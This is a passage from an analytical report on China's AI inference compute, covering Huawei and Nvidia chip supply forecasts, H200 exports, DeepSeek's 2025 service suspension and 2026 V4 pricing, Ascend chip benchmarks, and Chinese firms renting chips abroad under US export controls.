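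A third is a realistic figure. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI keeps about half its price as gross margin while Moonshot sells close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 a little under four times as expensive to run. But K2.6 is also weaker, scoring close to GPT-5 and 8 points below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If it needed three times as many tokens for the same task, the ratio would return to 10 to 1, and its low cost per token doesn't matter on tasks it cannot do at all. American companies can also run K2.6 themselves where it is good enough.

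The share of chips used for inference may differ too. ChinaTalk's figures imply that 77% of the chips in active service in China run inference, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about half at OpenAI. If those shares held for whole countries, the ratio would fall from 10 to 1 to 6.5 to 1. They may well not, because the two Chinese developers that publish accounts, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent far less than half of their compute budgets on inference.

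Token counts would be a more direct test because they measure the work that chips do, but the largest published counts do not separate countries. Google said in 2026 that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, and the research firm Exponential View estimated the worldwide rate at about 5 billion. Google's total also includes many short search summaries and probably combines input and output tokens.

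Two other measures of use do not confirm a tenfold difference in work done. ChinaTalk put Chinese companies' use of AI through APIs at about 40% of the American level, but this was largely a judgement about how far Chinese businesses have adopted AI. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If the Chinese firms charge less per token, as Moonshot does, the gap in tokens is smaller than the gap in revenue.

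The number of people who use AI is a poor guide to how many AI workers a country's chips can support, because a country can provide a chatbot to most of its population with few chips. China's internet registry counted 602 million people who had used generative AI by December 2025, including anyone who had tried it once. ChinaTalk estimated that some 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100-equivalents. At the slower rate it assumed for business customers, they would need about 16,000, still under 7% of its total for Chinese inference.

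### Forecasts of China's chip supply

*China's AI Chip Deficit* compares the planned output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia's under two sets of assumptions. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote it after the H200 announcement of December 2025. In the median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The aggressive case doubles each number. Nvidia's output starts at 4.5 million chips and grows by 50% a year. Even in the aggressive case, the computing power of Huawei's output falls from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the median case, it falls to 1% in 2027.

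Later estimates were closer to the aggressive case but did not change the conclusion much. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had made 800,000 chips in 2025, the same as McGuire's higher number, and would make 1.5 million in 2026. Those 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million are equivalent to 23 million, so Huawei's share is still under 4%.

Memory is the main near-term limit on Huawei's production. Of the 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI expected only 240,000 to use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI assumed the stockpile would run out in 2026. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

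H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, so they understate what some of these chips can do in decode. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but similar memory bandwidth. Huawei's expected 2026 production would have a total bandwidth of about 3.9 million terabytes per second. If all of Nvidia's chips had the 8 terabytes per second of its B300, Nvidia's total would be about 47 million. Huawei's share would then be roughly 8%, twice its share of arithmetic, so its gap with Nvidia is still large but smaller for decode than for training. These figures make no allowance for Huawei's less mature software.

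It is harder to say whether this supply meets Chinese demand. ChinaTalk calculated that if inference demand grew 2, 5 or 10 times during 2026, China would need about 5, 11 or 22 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Huawei's 880,000 would barely help. But all three scenarios assume that only a fifth of the chips are working at any time. Without that assumption, fivefold growth would need about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, less than ChinaTalk thinks China already has, and tenfold growth about 4.4 million. ChinaTalk's numbers therefore imply a severe shortage in 2026 only if demand grows very fast or companies leave most of their chips unused.

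Imported H200s could increase China's chip supply faster than Huawei can. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that the American cap would allow about 890,000 H200s, assuming US sales of a little under 2 million H200s and comparable AMD chips. It calculated that these would raise China's processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline. Since an H200 has the computing power of one H100, that baseline is at most about 350,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei alone is two and a half times as high. Relative to Epoch AI's figure, H200s at the cap would roughly double China's new supply, a much smaller increase than IAPS calculated. McGuire's forecast assumed 3 million H200s in 2026, more than three times the cap.

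IAPS also calculated that with 100,000 H200s DeepSeek could serve over 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported having. These would have to be light users. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's employees each use around 1 million output tokens a day. At the rate vLLM reported, 100,000 H200s could support at most 19 million people using AI that heavily, and long prompts would reduce that number.

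Few of the H200s had reached mainland China by late November 2026. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong. Beijing had let some in but had not approved large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each. If half of the chips in Hong Kong were used for inference at DeepSeek's February 2025 rate, they could run about 15 million streams.

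## DeepSeek's suspended top-ups and later shortages in China

In early 2025 DeepSeek publicly turned users away, something a count of the chips in a country does not show. A few weeks later, it published how many chips its service was using.

### January and February 2025

A few days after R1's release, Heim and Huang wrote that DeepSeek's ability to handle a surge of users "remains untested" and that limited compute would cause it difficulties. They added that AI companies with more compute had recently suffered disruptions when usage jumped.

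DeepSeek soon stopped people without a Chinese phone number from signing up. In its notice, the company blamed large-scale malicious attacks, but Heim suspected a lack of chips. On the Just Security podcast, he said DeepSeek seemed to have had "a little bit of a compute crunch" and too few resources to deploy its model.

On 6 February DeepSeek suspended API top-ups, the prepayments developers make to use its models. In a notice quoted in Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand*, it cited "current server resource constraints" and said that existing balances would still work. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups*, heavy traffic had caused two weeks of server problems. DeepSeek refused new payments to protect developers who had already paid. Its API prices rose two days later, but *DeepSeek Halts API Service* (Ning, 2025)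 describes this as the end of a discount.

DeepSeek reopened top-ups on 25 February, after 19 days. A representative said in a company chat group that server resources would remain constrained during the day, The Japan Times reported. The same day, Alibaba launched a preview of a competing model, QwQ-Max.

Heim's podcast remark was about the sign-up limit, and he made it about two weeks after R1's release, so probably before the top-up suspension. A 2026 Asia Society essay draws on DeepSeek's service problems more broadly, calling its frequent failures "the telltale signs of an inference fleet straining under load." The essay defends export controls and urges Washington to tighten them, but does not compare DeepSeek's failures with those of American companies.

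### Possible causes of the February shortage

DeepSeek clearly ran short of inference capacity, but export controls are only one possible cause. Demand had jumped within weeks, probably faster than any company could have installed servers.

DeepSeek had also given inference a small share of its chips. On the day for which it published operating data, two days after top-ups resumed, inference used at most 2,224 H800s, slightly more than the 2,048 it had used to train V3. If DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, as SemiAnalysis estimated, inference used less than 5% of them at its peak that day. Even if it had only 5,000, more than half would have been free for research and other work.

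Renting enough chips to double DeepSeek's average of 1,814 for the whole suspension would have cost only about $1.7 million, at the $2 per chip per hour that DeepSeek assumed. Heim and Huang had written that DeepSeek had unlimited access to Chinese and foreign cloud providers, which the controls did not then cover. DeepSeek may still have struggled to find enough well-connected chips at short notice.

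DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, later described priorities that fit these figures. In minutes of a May 2026 investor meeting, leaked that July and excerpted in 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), he said the company had worked hard to serve the users who arrived in early 2025 but had not tried to keep them or make money from them. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that DeepSeek considered closing its consumer products at one point that year. DeepSeek did not officially confirm that the minutes were authentic (Feng, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, 2026).

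DeepSeek was still short of chips, since with more of them it could have served customers without cutting research. In the same minutes, Liang Wenfeng said that a lack of compute stopped DeepSeek from building larger models. The February shortage is therefore reasonable evidence that DeepSeek had to ration chips between research and service, but weak evidence that export controls were the reason it turned customers away. It is also a poor guide to China as a whole, because many Chinese businesses and government bodies connected R1 to their own systems that year.

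American companies ration their services too, despite having legal access to the best chips. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and imposed rate limits to manage demand, and that Chinese developers had followed. DeepSeek was then charging $3.48 per million output tokens for its best model, compared with $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic. A company that charges so much less than its rivals should expect more demand per chip, so part of any shortage at DeepSeek comes from its pricing.

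The length of a shortage gives some indication of its cause. A jump in demand should cause a shortage for weeks or months, until the company adds servers, whereas export controls could cause one for years. If a well-funded company still cannot get enough chips, the problem is supply. But a worldwide scarcity of chips could also last for years and leave well-funded companies short, so export controls are the likelier cause only if rivals with free access to chips recover sooner. DeepSeek's February suspension was short and the company appeared able to afford more capacity, so a surge in demand and its own priorities explain the suspension at least as well as export controls do.

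### Later shortages at Chinese developers

According to reports in 2025, chip shortages were hindering the launch of R2, the planned successor to R1. Export controls are a plausible cause of the delay, because Washington blocked H20 sales from April to July that year. But technical problems can also delay a model, and DeepSeek did not release its next major model, V4, until April 2026.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released its GLM 4.7 model in December 2025. Demand for its coding service then overwhelmed its servers, and it capped new sign-ups at 20% of the earlier daily number, according to the Asia Society essay. As at DeepSeek, the shortage may have depended partly on how the company divided its compute between research and customers. Inference took only 5% of Z.ai's compute spending in the first half of 2025. If that split still held when Z.ai imposed the cap, moving 5% of its research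 compute to customers would have roughly doubled its capacity to serve them. That figure predates the cap, however, and spending on inference may have grown considerably by then.

On 6 December 2026 MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax responded by redesigning the whole system. In its attention calculations, which relate each token to earlier text, M4 uses only about 0.2% of the data. Yan said M4 had become 55 times as efficient in two months. The redesign fits Brookings' argument that scarcity makes engineers inventive, but Yan was still dissatisfied with the result.

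Liang Wenfeng has made a similar complaint about China's whole industry. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports his view that China is six to 18 months behind the United States, mainly because of limited computing power. In the leaked minutes, he said that less compute also gives Chinese researchers fewer chances to experiment, which holds back their skills. Heim similarly argues that a country short of chips improves its models more slowly. Founders have an interest in blaming hardware for their models' weaknesses, but these two companies had also chosen to put most of their chips into research.

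### DeepSeek's V4 prices

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two versions, the large V4-Pro and the cheaper V4-Flash. It said that "constraints in high-end compute capacity" limited the availability of V4-Pro, which cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash. According to Chow and Chen in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, DeepSeek expected slow service until the second half of the year, when Huawei would ship its Ascend 950PR supernodes (large groups of linked chips) at scale. DeepSeek also expected V4-Pro's price to fall sharply then.

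The price fell sooner, and then rose again:

| Date in 2026 | V4-Flash (yuan per million output tokens) | V4-Pro (yuan per million output tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April, at launch | 2 | 24 |
| 23 May, when DeepSeek made its V4-Pro discount permanent | 2 | 6 |
| From 17 August, peak hours | 9 | 27 |
| From 17 August, off-peak hours | 4.5 | 13.5 |

DeepSeek cut its price by 75% in May but did not say whether its supply had increased, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026). In the leaked minutes, Liang Wenfeng said he had set the price high at first for fear of too much demand, then cut it to a quarter. He also thought that doubling the price would hardly reduce use. If he was right, the launch price did little to ration chips, and the cut is poor evidence that Huawei's chips had arrived or that the shortage had ended.

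The August increase is better evidence that DeepSeek was still short of chips. The company said it was changing prices "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). Charging half as much in off-peak hours encourages customers to move work away from the busiest times, which makes sense if chips are short then. *DeepSeek宣布API涨价* (张) also lists a limit of 500 simultaneous requests for V4-Pro, presumably per customer, and 2,500 for V4-Flash.

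Commercial motives could explain part of the increase. Charging more brings in more revenue if usage barely falls. DeepSeek was raising money and preparing to list on the stock market. It also released an improved V4-Pro on the day it announced the new prices.

DeepSeek had raised $7 billion in June, according to Fortune (2026), so a lack of money did not cause the shortage. Liang Wenfeng told investors that he considered a price reasonable if it recovered the cost of new equipment in ten months. At that rate of return, a company that could buy chips freely would have good reason to buy many more. In a December interview with Leong (2026), *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, Yang, Asia bureau chief of the news site The Information, discussed why DeepSeek and Moonshot had more money than compute to spend it on.

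The 2026 shortage is therefore much clearer evidence of limited supply than the February 2025 suspension was. American chip controls explain part of the shortage, as do American limits on chipmaking equipment, which Reuters notes have held back Huawei's production. But Beijing's reluctance to approve H200 imports also kept American chips out. Demand was straining suppliers outside China too, and no good comparison shows how much sooner American companies recovered.

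### Whether Huawei's chips relieved DeepSeek

According to ChinaTalk's account of the leaked minutes, Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s and sold more to bigger internet companies. Liang Wenfeng reportedly said those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips." If that is accurate, the controls had limited DeepSeek's supply of American chips without cutting it off.

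On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek announced that Ascend chips were carrying large-scale user traffic for a newer model, V4.1 Flash (叶, 2026, *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*). It published the code that runs the model on those chips and compared Ascend with an unnamed competing chip. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) reproduces the comparison figures. The last column is calculated from those figures.

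| Measure | Ascend | Competing chip | Ascend relative to competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, tokens per second per chip | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Decode, tokens per second per chip | 7,409 | 17,840 | 42% |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds | 135% |
| Revenue per chip per hour, at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 37% |

Ascend comes closer to its competitor in decode than in prefill, as expected of a chip that is weaker in arithmetic than in memory bandwidth. If the Ascend 950s perform as in the table, 16,000 of them could generate as many tokens as about 6,600 of the competing chips. That would be a large addition for DeepSeek, whose whole service ran on 2,224 H800s in February 2025.

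Requests had also become much longer. The average input on the Ascend system was about 98,000 tokens, roughly 20 times as much text as DeepSeek's chips had held in memory while generating each token in February 2025. DeepSeek reused stored results for 97.2% of this input, so it had to process fewer than 3,000 new tokens per request on average. But long requests still use memory and bandwidth during decode.

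Huawei's chips eased DeepSeek's shortage but did not end it. They were serving the smaller model, and DeepSeek was still quoting off-peak prices in December, which suggests that busy hours remained a problem. Liang Wenfeng told investors in November that Huawei was about two years behind, according to HardverFokusz.hu.

The larger benefit of moving inference to Chinese chips may be to research. Zhong Xinlong, an analyst at the CCID research institute, said in 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) that the move could free high-end chips for developing new models. Huawei may eventually supply chips for training too. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported in September that Liang Wenfeng expected Huawei's first training chips as early as the fourth quarter.

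### Idle chips in China and rented chips abroad

Some Chinese chips stood idle while developers reported shortages. In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, the journalist Amanda Liang (2026) attributed the shortage of advanced capacity to rapid growth in token use by language models and agents. She reported that part of China's lower- and mid-tier capacity remained underused because of incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers. Luong also cites a report of underused data centres in inland provinces.

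Better software could bring some of these chips into use without a change in American policy. In October 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the system behind its services, which runs on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). Zhong said that sharing such tools should make it cheaper to move models between Chinese chips, but that DeepSeek had not released all the parts a complete service needs, including its distributed cache and the software that balances work between groups of chips. Older chips in scattered centres may also be too slow or poorly connected for the largest models, even with better software.

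China also divides its compute among many developers. Liang Wenfeng said in the leaked minutes that the country had too many companies building general-purpose models, which left each with fewer resources, and that three or four would be enough. A merger or a government decision could therefore ease the shortage at one leading company even if China's total compute stayed the same. Chi and Xu report that China's computing power for AI rose by 146% in the year to September 2026, but shortages continued, so demand for advanced capacity must have grown quickly too.

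Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. Tencent has reportedly leased 100,000 processors from the American company Oracle, about 45 times as many as DeepSeek used for inference at its peak in February 2025. With leases this large, the number of chips inside China understates how many its companies can use. The leases also weaken any claim that export controls had already imposed a hard limit on those companies.

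The November 2026 rule on remote access could change this. Yang told Leong that she had seen no sign of the Commerce Department repealing the rule, and thought Washington was very unlikely to leave remote access unrestricted.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). The forecast suggests that rented chips have been important to Moonshot's research. The delay could be shorter, since the rule allows licences and exempts data centres that supply smaller amounts of compute.
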